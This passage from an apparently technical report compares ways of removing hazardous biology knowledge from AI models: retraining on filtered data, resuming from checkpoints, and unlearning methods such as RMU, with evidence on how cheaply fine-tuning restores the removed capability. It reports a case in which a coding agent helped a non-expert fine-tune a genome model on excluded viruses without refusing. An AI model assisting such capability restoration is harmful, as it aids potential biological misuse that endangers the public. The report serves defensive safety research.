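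A developer can't skip this by reusing the old settings, because a model pretrained on filtered text is a new base model, and Ettinger and colleagues say they have to search for good settings for each base model. The old post-training data also needs checking, because any examples that the dangerous model wrote may contain the knowledge that the filter removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a form of distillation in which the final model learns the skills of two specialised "teacher" models. Anyone retraining such a system on filtered data would need to retrain the teachers too, or at least filter their output.

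Evaluations come last, including the slow ones that involve people. As a rough guess, the main example would take a few weeks to build the filter, four months for pretraining, and one or two months for post-training and testing. The total is about half a year, during which the developer also loses any revenue the model would have earned.

The model's design becomes outdated in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that training runs are not worthwhile beyond a certain length, with a central estimate of 8.6 months and a range from 6.1 to 14.2. Training methods have been improving by a factor of about three a year, and the computing power that a dollar buys has been growing by a factor of about 1.35 a year. A developer that starts later, with better methods and chips, can therefore overtake one whose run has gone on too long.

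Epoch AI's limit applies to a single training run, but the same reasoning counts against repeating one. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, a developer that spends nine months training a model and another nine training an identical copy on filtered data ends up with an 18-month-old design, which a new run could match with about a fifth of the compute. This problem may become more common, because training times for frontier models have grown about 1.4-fold a year and Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around 2027. It's much less serious for a model that took six weeks to train.

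Retraining from the start is therefore most attractive when the original run was short and the developer needs the capability to be absent from the weights, usually because it wants to publish them. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted far more fine-tuning than models with protections added afterwards, and this resistance is the main benefit of spending the extra months.

### Resuming from a checkpoint

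A developer with saved checkpoints might hope to go back to the last one made before the model saw any hazardous text, then continue with filtered data. If that checkpoint came 80 percent of the way through pretraining in the main example, the rest would cost about $225 million and take 23 days.

The idea predates today's language models. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) wanted to let people withdraw their personal data from a trained system without forcing its owner to retrain it from scratch. Their method, SISA, divides the training data into shards and trains an independent model on each, one slice at a time, saving a checkpoint before each new slice. The system then combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. If someone withdraws a record, the owner retrains only the model that used it, starting from the checkpoint saved before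 the slice containing that record.

With S shards of R slices each, handling a single deletion can be up to (R + 1) × S ÷ 2 times as fast as retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices, for a best case of 510 times. With several deletions, the speed-up fell sharply, to 4.63 times for eight deletions from a simple dataset of purchases and 1.36 times for 39 deletions from the ImageNet collection of photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet also fell by more than 19 percentage points because each model had learned from so little data. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss considerably.

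SISA works best for removing a few records, each held in a single shard. A subject such as virology is spread over a huge number of documents, so every shard would contain some of it and every model would need retraining. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous deletions from several shards among SISA's limitations. Researchers are still developing SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, applies it to image classifiers. But splitting a large language model into 20 separately trained ones would probably lose much of the benefit of its size.

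Ordinary checkpoints have the same problem, because developers usually shuffle their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues' corpus contained about 410 million documents, and each training step used about 4 million tokens, or about 3,400 documents. Even their most lenient filter flagged 0.94 percent of documents. If the order was random, the unfiltered model was trained on about 30 flagged documents in its first step. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the model's public download page, mentions 101 checkpoints from pretraining. If these are evenly spaced, the earliest one after the random starting weights had already been trained on tens of thousands of flagged documents, which leaves no clean checkpoint to return to.

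Resuming is more likely to work when the hazardous text is concentrated late in training. Midtraining often adds many scientific papers, which made up nearly a quarter of the tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' second phase. That phase was one-eleventh of their training. Repeating the same share of training in the main example would cost about $100 million and take 11 days, plus post-training and testing.

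Filtering only the second phase would not remove what the model learned in the first, though. The keyword list flagged a similar share of documents in both phases, and the first phase was much longer, so about four-fifths of the flagged documents were in pretraining. It is not known whether the remaining fifth contributed most of the model's dangerous knowledge. All of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were trained on filtered data in both phases, so their results don't show what filtering only the second would achieve. They have published the unfiltered checkpoint from the end of pretraining, so somebody could run that experiment with fairly little compute.

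A developer can run the proxy benchmark and a relearning test on its own model's checkpoint from just before midtraining. A low benchmark score alone isn't enough, because the model may have learned a good deal that doesn't yet show in its answers. If it also relearns the subject about as slowly as a model never trained on it, it is reasonable to resume training from there. If it relearns quickly, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint and loses much of the saving.

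*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how far back retraining needs to start. It compares models whose pretraining began to include safety-related data at different points. Under ordinary use, it was best to start at the beginning or 20 percent of the way through. These results concern models' behavior rather than their knowledge, which may be harder to remove. Still, they give little reason to expect that filtering only the last few percent of the data will be enough.

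### Filtering the next model instead

Large developers are usually planning another model already. Adding a filter to that run costs much less than retraining the old model, because the developer pays for the filter and the replacement text but not for an extra pretraining run. The new model also uses the latest methods and chips, so the developer avoids rebuilding an ageing design. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November, describes an example of deferring the work. Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the model's training corpus, and they say that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms".

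Retraining from filtered data is often the sensible course for a company that offers its model only through its own service. It doesn't change the existing model, so the company still has to guard or withhold that model until the replacement is ready. Retraining doesn't help if the weights are already public.

The next model may also not involve new pretraining. Developers often release several models from one base, improving each with more post-training, and a filter on the pretraining data can't change a base that already exists. Even a new pretraining run can bring the knowledge back if its corpus includes synthetic text that the dangerous model wrote, so the developer has to filter that text too. A filter that is only planned is also easy to drop when the schedule slips. A developer that chooses this route should build and test the filter now, while it still has the evaluations that revealed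 the danger and the people who understand them.

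## How well a model retrained on filtered data stays ignorant

Retraining takes months, which is worthwhile only if the new model stays ignorant of the hazardous subject even when others have its weights and can train it further. Researchers have tested this on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. One group's filtered models still lagged behind an unfiltered one after 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while another group's caught up for less than $80 of chip time.

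### What a filtered model still knows

Multiple-choice scores can understate how much knowledge a filter has removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, their unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the model trained with their strictest filter scored 35.4 percent, keeping more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. On the cloze version, which hides the options, the same filter cut the score from 36.3 percent to 24.4 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The filtered model had probably lost the specialist facts but could still rule out implausible options.

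Less strict filters worked almost as well. O'Brien and colleagues tried four combinations of the keyword list and the classifier across the two phases of training. The models scored between 34.0 and 36.8 percent on multiple choice and between 24.4 and 26.8 percent on the cloze version. A developer can therefore use a classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword list flagged, without making the filtering much less effective.

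Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, removing a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. Because the unfiltered model beat guessing by less than nine points, even a perfect filter could not have lowered its accuracy much, so this experiment is better evidence that filtering does little damage than that it works.

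OpenAI saw no clear effect, but it had removed much less. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI had screened the pretraining data with filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, and had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests but was trained without the same halving. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same examples as for gpt-oss, and tested both on biology. If the halving had mattered, gpt-oss should have done worse, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

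That result is a useful warning against removing only some of the text on a subject, because if several papers report the same fact, a model can probably learn it from half of them. It is much weaker evidence about removing nearly all the text, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do. OpenAI's two models also weren't a matched pair like Anthropic's, so other differences in their training could have hidden a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI all first posted their results in August 2025, so none of the three studies covers a model from the past year.

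Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the training data and expressed the effect as lost compute. They took a filtered model's loss on medical papers, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match it. When they removed medical tokens, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

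A 7,000-fold slowdown can't be compared directly with a drop of a few points on a quiz. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. Rathi and Radford's other tests are easier to interpret. Their filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When the model trained with token filtering wrote answers to ordinary health questions, they were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Removing whole documents had a milder effect on the written answers.

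### How much fine-tuning brings the subject back

In the longest relearning test on language models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but remained behind the unfiltered model. The researchers report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best protections added after training.

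Those protections used circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a finished model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal activity while harmless text is processed as before. A stronger version also disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that the model learns to resist such disturbances. Before anyone tampered with the weights, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the cloze version. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt included 16 worked examples, while filtering held up better, on average, against a computer-generated prefix designed to draw out correct answers.

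Filtering held up better than circuit breaking once researchers changed the models' weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except one, in which the researchers directly altered the models' internal activity while asking multiple-choice questions. Models with both protections did best overall, so a developer that retrains still has a reason to apply unlearning afterwards.

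Fine-tuning on the WMDP papers was a demanding test of the models' ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 80,000 of the documents their classifier had rated most hazardous, and the models learned less from these than from the same number of tokens from the papers. They expect that someone with everything the filter had removed would be able to teach the models more than this sample suggests.

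A determined attacker could fine-tune a model for far more than 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't a large amount of fine-tuning, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the 10,000-step run, which used 305 million tokens, costs about $50 in chip time, and conclude that less than $100 would reverse the filter. But they assume that 305 million tokens are enough for a full recovery, and the filtered models had not caught up by then, so the $50 attack only partly worked.

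Good training material may be harder to get than chips. The WMDP forget set contains only about 150 million tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues trained on it twice. They think assembling a similar collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. The forget set's papers are public, so the money would pay for selecting papers rather than getting access to them. They also say it is poorly understood how much the effort spent on such a dataset affects how well it works.

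Rathi and Radford's results are less favourable to document filtering. They compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the forget set, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the model treated with RMU, and the model trained with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many. On this measure, filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was only a little more durable than unlearning.

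### Text loss and quiz scores

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) seems to show fine-tuning undoing document filtering almost at once. Glarou and Jaggi propose a method for actively suppressing a subject during pretraining, and use ordinary filtering as one of their comparisons. For that comparison, they ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20 percent of the tokens. They then trained a model with about 1 billion weights on the rest and fine-tuned it on medical papers. It matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after 3,000 times as many.

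The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | 6.9-billion-weight models | 1-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine in general |
| Removed from pretraining data | Up to 8.4 percent of documents | 20 percent of tokens |
| Pretraining | 550 billion tokens | About 21 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning settings | The same for every model | The fastest found for each model |
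| Measure | Correct answers on WMDP-Bio | Loss on medical papers |
| Result | Still behind after 305 million tokens | Caught up after 0.1 million tokens |

The use of loss as the measure probably matters most. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a medical paper are ordinary English, section headings, statistical phrases and references. A model could learn what such a paper looks like from 100,000 tokens, but that is roughly 75,000 words, the length of a novel, and too little to learn medicine from. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained their models on educational web pages, so even a few papers would have taught the filtered model a good deal about the genre. The unfiltered model, which set the target, did not get this extra training. The filtered model could therefore match the unfiltered model's loss while still knowing much less medicine.

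Style has little effect on a model's quiz score, which rises only when the model starts to choose the correct answer, and that generally requires the relevant fact. Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test used the same subject and the same kind of measure as Glarou and Jaggi's, and also made document filtering look weak. A fairer version would also fine-tune the unfiltered model on the same papers, then compare the two models' answers to medical questions.

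The filtered models in the smaller experiment also had less knowledge to catch up on. O'Brien and colleagues used about 180 times as much computation in pretraining, so their unfiltered model had learned more. Medicine is also much harder to remove than specialist virology. Medical facts appear in news stories, school textbooks and advice columns, so even a 20 percent cut may leave many of them behind. Finally, Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fine-tuning settings that worked fastest against each model, as a serious attacker would. O'Brien and colleagues used the same settings throughout, so their figures may overstate how long a filtered model would resist such an attack.

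A developer checking its own retrained model should therefore test it with questions and practical tasks, and give its testers time to tune the attack. Loss on hazardous papers is convenient for comparing filters on models too small to answer questions, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge of a subject a model has regained.

### Filtered models of proteins and genomes

Filtering has also been the usual safeguard for open biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Maiwald and colleagues tested it on protein models in a study published in October 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Some versions were trained on a large public collection of proteins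 and others on the same collection without viral proteins.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the researchers compared each ranking with laboratory results, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Filtering lowered the largest model's average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and hardly changed its results for other proteins. The models with fewer than 650 million weights showed no significant drop, mainly because even without filtering they had learned less about viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the largest model's drop, while two of the other viral families showed almost none.

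Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case was getting the largest model to predict viral sequences as well as its unfiltered counterpart, which took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The model with 650 million weights needed a sixth to a third as much computation, so the cost rises with size, but it would have to be much higher to deter anyone.

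Even fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed brought back some of the ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, its average correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, although the unfiltered model also improved with the same training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no similar recovery when they fine-tuned on encyclopaedia text, but laboratory results for other proteins are much closer to the missing subject.

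These results look much worse for filtering than those from language models, but the protein models were fine-tuned on far more data. Recovery took up to 1.4 billion tokens, more than four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest run. That much data was easy to find because public databases hold huge numbers of viral sequences, but well-chosen text on hazardous virology is much scarcer. Filtering therefore seems to protect a model best when the removed material is hard to collect again, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well.

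Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, regained filtered-out capability even faster. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe a test of this filter by researchers from Princeton, the AI company Scale AI and other organisations. Scale AI reports that 50 steps of fine-tuning restored some of the missing capability in less than an hour on one H100. The researchers also found useful information about the excluded viruses in the model's internal activity without any fine-tuning, so the model had apparently inferred part of it from the genomes in its training data.

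The restored ability was modest, with a correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and measurements. Maiwald and colleagues add that, in earlier work on fine-tuning Evo 2, nobody could tell how well the model would have done without the filter. If the filter had removed little, a quick recovery would be less surprising.

Reversing such a filter no longer takes much expertise. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how a person with no expertise in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fine-tune Evo 2 on the kind of virus excluded from its training data. It took one weekend, and the agent never refused. GovAI thinks the risk from the altered model is most likely low, because other public biological models already outperform it.

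### Information that arrives after training

A filter controls only what a model learns during training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget set. Filtering worked when the model had to answer from memory, but the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still read and reason about biology. Their success was partly by design, since the questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The experiment did not test how much a filtered model could help with a real project, which would require someone to find the right papers, combine them and notice errors.

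Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when it was given a passage containing the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage, as an attacker who has the weights could do.

Web search makes this a practical problem for current models. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse while working on biology problems, because OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improves results on its biological risk evaluations. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and trained the model on difficult tasks rather than only on papers. The tests on filtered language models have not included such an attacker. After this training, gpt-oss still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. That suggests some abilities are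 hard to add by fine-tuning, although gpt-oss is now more than a year old.

A company that offers its model only through its own service can block search results about hazardous subjects or screen what the model writes after reading them. Filtering training data is most needed for open-weight models, but their developers also have the least control over what people put in the prompt.

### Mislabelled documents and lost biology

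A classifier that scores well on labelled examples can still make a poor filter. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on artificial documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, did best, scoring 0.96 on a combined measure of precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The smaller classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents did not resemble real web pages closely enough.

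Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, but this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford think a large enough model can relearn most of the harmless material from what remains. In their experiments, though, the more aggressive filters reduced performance on every subject.

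Filtering weakens knowledge of nearby subjects first. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter made their largest model worse at biology questions as well as medical ones, though the effect on biology was about a third as large. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter also slightly reduced general knowledge, lowering the score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, from 44.9 to 43.2 percent. Using the classifier in the second phase brought it back to 44.8. These tests don't measure whether a filtered model would still be useful to someone developing a vaccine, who needs much of the same virology as someone making a weapon. A developer that sells to biologists would have to test that separately, and may need to keep an unfiltered version for approved customers.

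Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer all others. The model trained with whole documents removed refused other questions nearly as often as health questions. The model trained with tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and did not refuse other questions noticeably more often.

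Filtering would not help much against bad behaviour that takes little knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and that a model needs no such facts to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request.

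### Whether stronger models can fill the gap

Rathi and Radford worry that the benefits of filtering could reverse in very capable models. Such a model might learn a hazardous subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. It might also infer some of the missing knowledge from related science that the filter left in place.

The evidence so far points the other way, but it comes from small models. Filtering had a larger effect on bigger models, up to 1.8 billion weights in Rathi and Radford's tests and 3 billion in Maiwald and colleagues'. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models also seemed to need data on each viral family to learn about it. When the researchers removed only some of the families, the model with 650 million weights did worse mainly on those, and did not make up the loss by generalising from their relatives.

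As a share of the original training, Rathi and Radford's larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up than their smaller ones, while Maiwald and colleagues' needed more. Part of the disagreement arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning would count as a smaller share, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Glarou and Jaggi report the number of fine-tuning tokens directly, and for their filtered models it changed little, falling from 0.13 million for the smallest to 0.10 million for the largest. The number of tokens is also closer to what an attacker has to collect.

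Leading models are far larger than any of these and have had much more post-training, including training to reason at length. But reasoning is a poor substitute for laboratory results. This is the main reason to expect filtering to keep working for virology.

Even if a stronger model can work out the missing knowledge, filtering may still make misuse easier to detect when the developer hosts the model. Rathi and Radford point out that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, which gives classifiers more to examine than a quick answer from memory would.

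## Unlearning: removing a capability from the finished model

To avoid months of retraining, the developer can train the existing model a little further, using an objective that makes it worse at the hazardous subject. This can take days and cost a tiny fraction of what the original training did. But the model usually regains the capability after a little fine-tuning, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Methods from the past year resist this much better in small tests, but they are not yet proven enough to rely on when releasing a model's weights.

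### What to forget and what to keep

The developer first assembles a forget set. The experts who built the WMDP forget set defined the threat, chose the relevant subfields and then selected papers from databases. A developer facing a new hazard may not want to wait for experts to do this. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a substitute from a single keyword, such as "biosecurity". The model listed 10 subfields and wrote 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four kinds of reader, from elementary school pupils to PhDs. It then expanded each of the 800 points into five textbook chapters, and the researchers kept the 20,000 longest sentences.

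Unlearning with either the generated textbook or the experts' papers lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, from 67.5 to 30.9 percent. For Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, the papers lowered the score from 71.0 to 27.8 percent, but the textbook lowered it only to 49.2 percent. A developer could reasonably start with generated text while experts prepare a better set.

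The retain set is often general text, such as encyclopaedia articles, which does little to preserve the model's knowledge of subjects close to the hazard. When Zhu and colleagues used the experts' papers for unlearning on Mistral, its score fell from 72.9 to 60.4 percent on college biology questions and from 57.8 to 44.3 percent on college medicine. Adding ordinary biology to the retain set would probably help, but the closer that text is to the forget set, the more retaining one conflicts with forgetting the other.

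The developer then chooses an objective, trains the model briefly, and compares its abilities before and after. This comparison has to be broad. Zhu and colleagues also tried a forget set collected from CTFTime, a website about hacking competitions. Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, didn't change, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2 to 4.5 percent. A developer that checked only MMLU would have missed this loss. The last step is the relearning test, and if the model fails it, the developer tries again with different settings.

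### Three objectives

Most unlearning methods minimise the sum of two terms, one for the forget set and one for the retain set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) compares three objectives that represent the main approaches.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

Loss = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

Here L is the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If that probability is 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it is 0.001, the loss is 6.9. Because the forget-set loss has a minus sign in front of it, training makes the correct token in a hazardous text less and less likely. α sets how much the retain set counts. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so training can keep reducing the total by making the model worse at hazardous text. Without a strong retain term,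 the whole model can collapse.

Maximum entropy has a natural stopping point. It trains the model to be completely uncertain about hazardous text:

Loss = D(predictions on forget text, uniform distribution) + α × L(retain)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, D reaches zero when the model gives every token a probability of about 0.002 percent. Training with this objective can still do a lot of damage to the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, searched for values of α between 50 and 600 to keep the rest of the model working. Zhu and colleagues could not keep their models fluent with this objective in preliminary trials.

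Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in the same paper as WMDP:

Loss = average of ‖h(t) − c × u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

For each token t, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, and h(t) is the list from one chosen layer. The list u is a random direction fixed in advance, and c sets its size. The first term pushes h(t) for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless target, so later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps h(t) for ordinary text close to h₀(t), its value in the original model.

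### The compute bill

The cost depends mostly on how many tokens the developer uses. Roland and colleagues pretrained a model of 800 million weights on about 16.1 billion tokens, with 672 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each step:

16.1 billion ÷ (672 × 1,024) ≈ 23,400 pretraining steps

2,000 unlearning steps ÷ 23,400 ≈ 8.5 percent of the original run

This assumes unlearning batches are as large as the pretraining ones. If each step used one batch from the forget set and one from the retain set, the share would be 17 percent. The share is high because the original run was short.

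For a large commercial model, suppose that the developer goes through the 150 million tokens of the WMDP forget set once, along with as many retain tokens, and that the original run used 30 trillion tokens:

300 million ÷ 30 trillion = 0.001 percent

RMU also has to run the original model on the retain text to obtain h₀(t). Running a model without adjusting its weights takes about a third as much computation as training it, so this step raises the share to about 0.0012 percent. For the $1.1 billion run priced earlier, that is about $13,000. One attempt is seldom enough because the results depend heavily on the settings. Three hundred attempts, each followed by a relearning run of similar size, would cost about $8 million, or 0.7 percent of the original run. Compute is not a serious obstacle, and assembling the forget set and evaluating the results will probably take more of the developer's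 time.

### Why the capability tends to survive

An unlearning objective rewards a change in how the model handles certain text. Many changes to the weights can achieve this, and preventing the model from using stored knowledge in its answers takes a much smaller change than erasing that knowledge. Gradual training that starts from weights containing the knowledge tends to find the smaller change, after which the objective does little to push the weights further.

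Lee and colleagues showed how serious this problem is by giving unlearning an unrealistically good target. They trained one small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. The second model, their "oracle", showed what perfectly unlearning Korean should produce. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two models were almost indistinguishable. As a control, they trained a new model with random starting weights to copy the oracle in the same way.

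Finally, they fine-tuned all three on Korean for up to 500 steps, trying several learning rates and recording the fastest recovery. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the control relearned it about as fast as the oracle. The result was the same when the task was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Since all three models behaved alike before fine-tuning, the difference must have come from what was left in the weights.

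No developer has an oracle to copy, because training one would mean retraining the model on filtered data. Real unlearning methods aim for a rough approximation of an ignorant model, so imitating one more closely is unlikely to fix them. The experiment is limited because its language models had only 100 million weights and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, whereas hazardous virology is a tiny part of a commercial model's. A few specialist facts might leave fainter traces than a whole language. The control also suggests a possible remedy, training a fresh copy on the unlearned model's outputs, but this takes far more computation than unlearning alone.

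Other researchers have looked for the place where the knowledge survives. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, blame what they call cover layers. On their account, unlearning changes a few layers enough to mask the knowledge, while other layers still hold it. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at patterns of activity instead. They ranked the directions in which a model's internal activity varies, from the most variable to the least. Unlearning mainly shifted the activity along the few most variable directions, which many different texts share, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that shift. Using a simplified model of training, they derived an approximate rule:

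Share of the change that an attack reverses ≈ 1 − exp(−k × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and k is a constant. An attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to reverse a change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The two accounts are compatible, and both have led to methods that are more robust than RMU, though neither is a complete explanation.

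### Telling recovery from new learning

If testers in an ordinary relearning test fine-tune a model on virology papers and it then answers virology questions, they can't tell whether it recovered old knowledge or learned from the papers. Deeb and Roger's test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) distinguishes the two by using facts that reveal nothing about one another. For example, learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain.

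Deeb and Roger divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157 questions. They applied unlearning to all five, fine-tuned the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. Any recovery on the fifth group had to come from knowledge still in the weights. They tried six learning rates and kept the result most favorable to the attacker. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score divided by the original model's score, both measured after the same fine-tuning.

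The study tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly with Llama 3. All three methods had recovery rates of at least 88 percent on historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, counting only models that kept at least 95 percent of their score on subjects they were meant to retain. The rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65 percent on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing will score about 25 percent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 38 percent. Even so, a rate of 88 percent means most of the knowledge survived.

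Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one series of tests on historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's score on retained subjects fell to 25 percent, a level at which the model was useless. Fine-tuning still recovered much of the information RMU was supposed to remove.

Their fourth collection consisted of random names and birth years, which they taught to the model by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. An early version of the paper reported that these facts came back too, but a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared more than once, with different years. After they removed the duplicates, gradient difference and training on wrong answers passed the test, with recovery rates below 35 percent, although RMU still failed. Facts added in a brief round of fine-tuning are probably easier to remove than facts learned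 in pretraining. Since hazardous capabilities usually come from pretraining, researchers who test their methods by teaching a model fictional facts and then removing them may be overestimating how well those methods work.

These experiments are two years old, but Roland and colleagues got similar results in July 2026 when they used maximum entropy as a comparison for a new pretraining method. They measured knowledge as a "compute ratio". A model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts text on a subject as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through its training, and a ratio of 1 means it matches the fully trained unfiltered model.

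In a model trained on children's stories, unlearning lowered the compute ratio for the unwanted topics to 0.84, and fine-tuning for 75 steps, with 128 stories from each topic, raised it back to 0.98. In models trained without those topics, the same fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.78 to 0.87. In the 800-million-weight model, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens mostly reversed the unlearning of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Compute ratios are calculated from loss, which is a poor measure of factual knowledge, but the comparison is still informative because the models trained without the topics still had lower ratios after the same fine-tuning.

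### Methods designed to last

Several groups have tried to make unlearning survive fine-tuning. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal activity on harmful text, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them. Deeb and Roger defeated RepNoise by searching more widely for a good learning rate. They also note that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. A third technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the model so that small changes to its weights won't undo the unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) lists it among the more promising defences, but in Lee and colleagues' tests both it and RepNoise weakened considerably after 500 steps of relearning.

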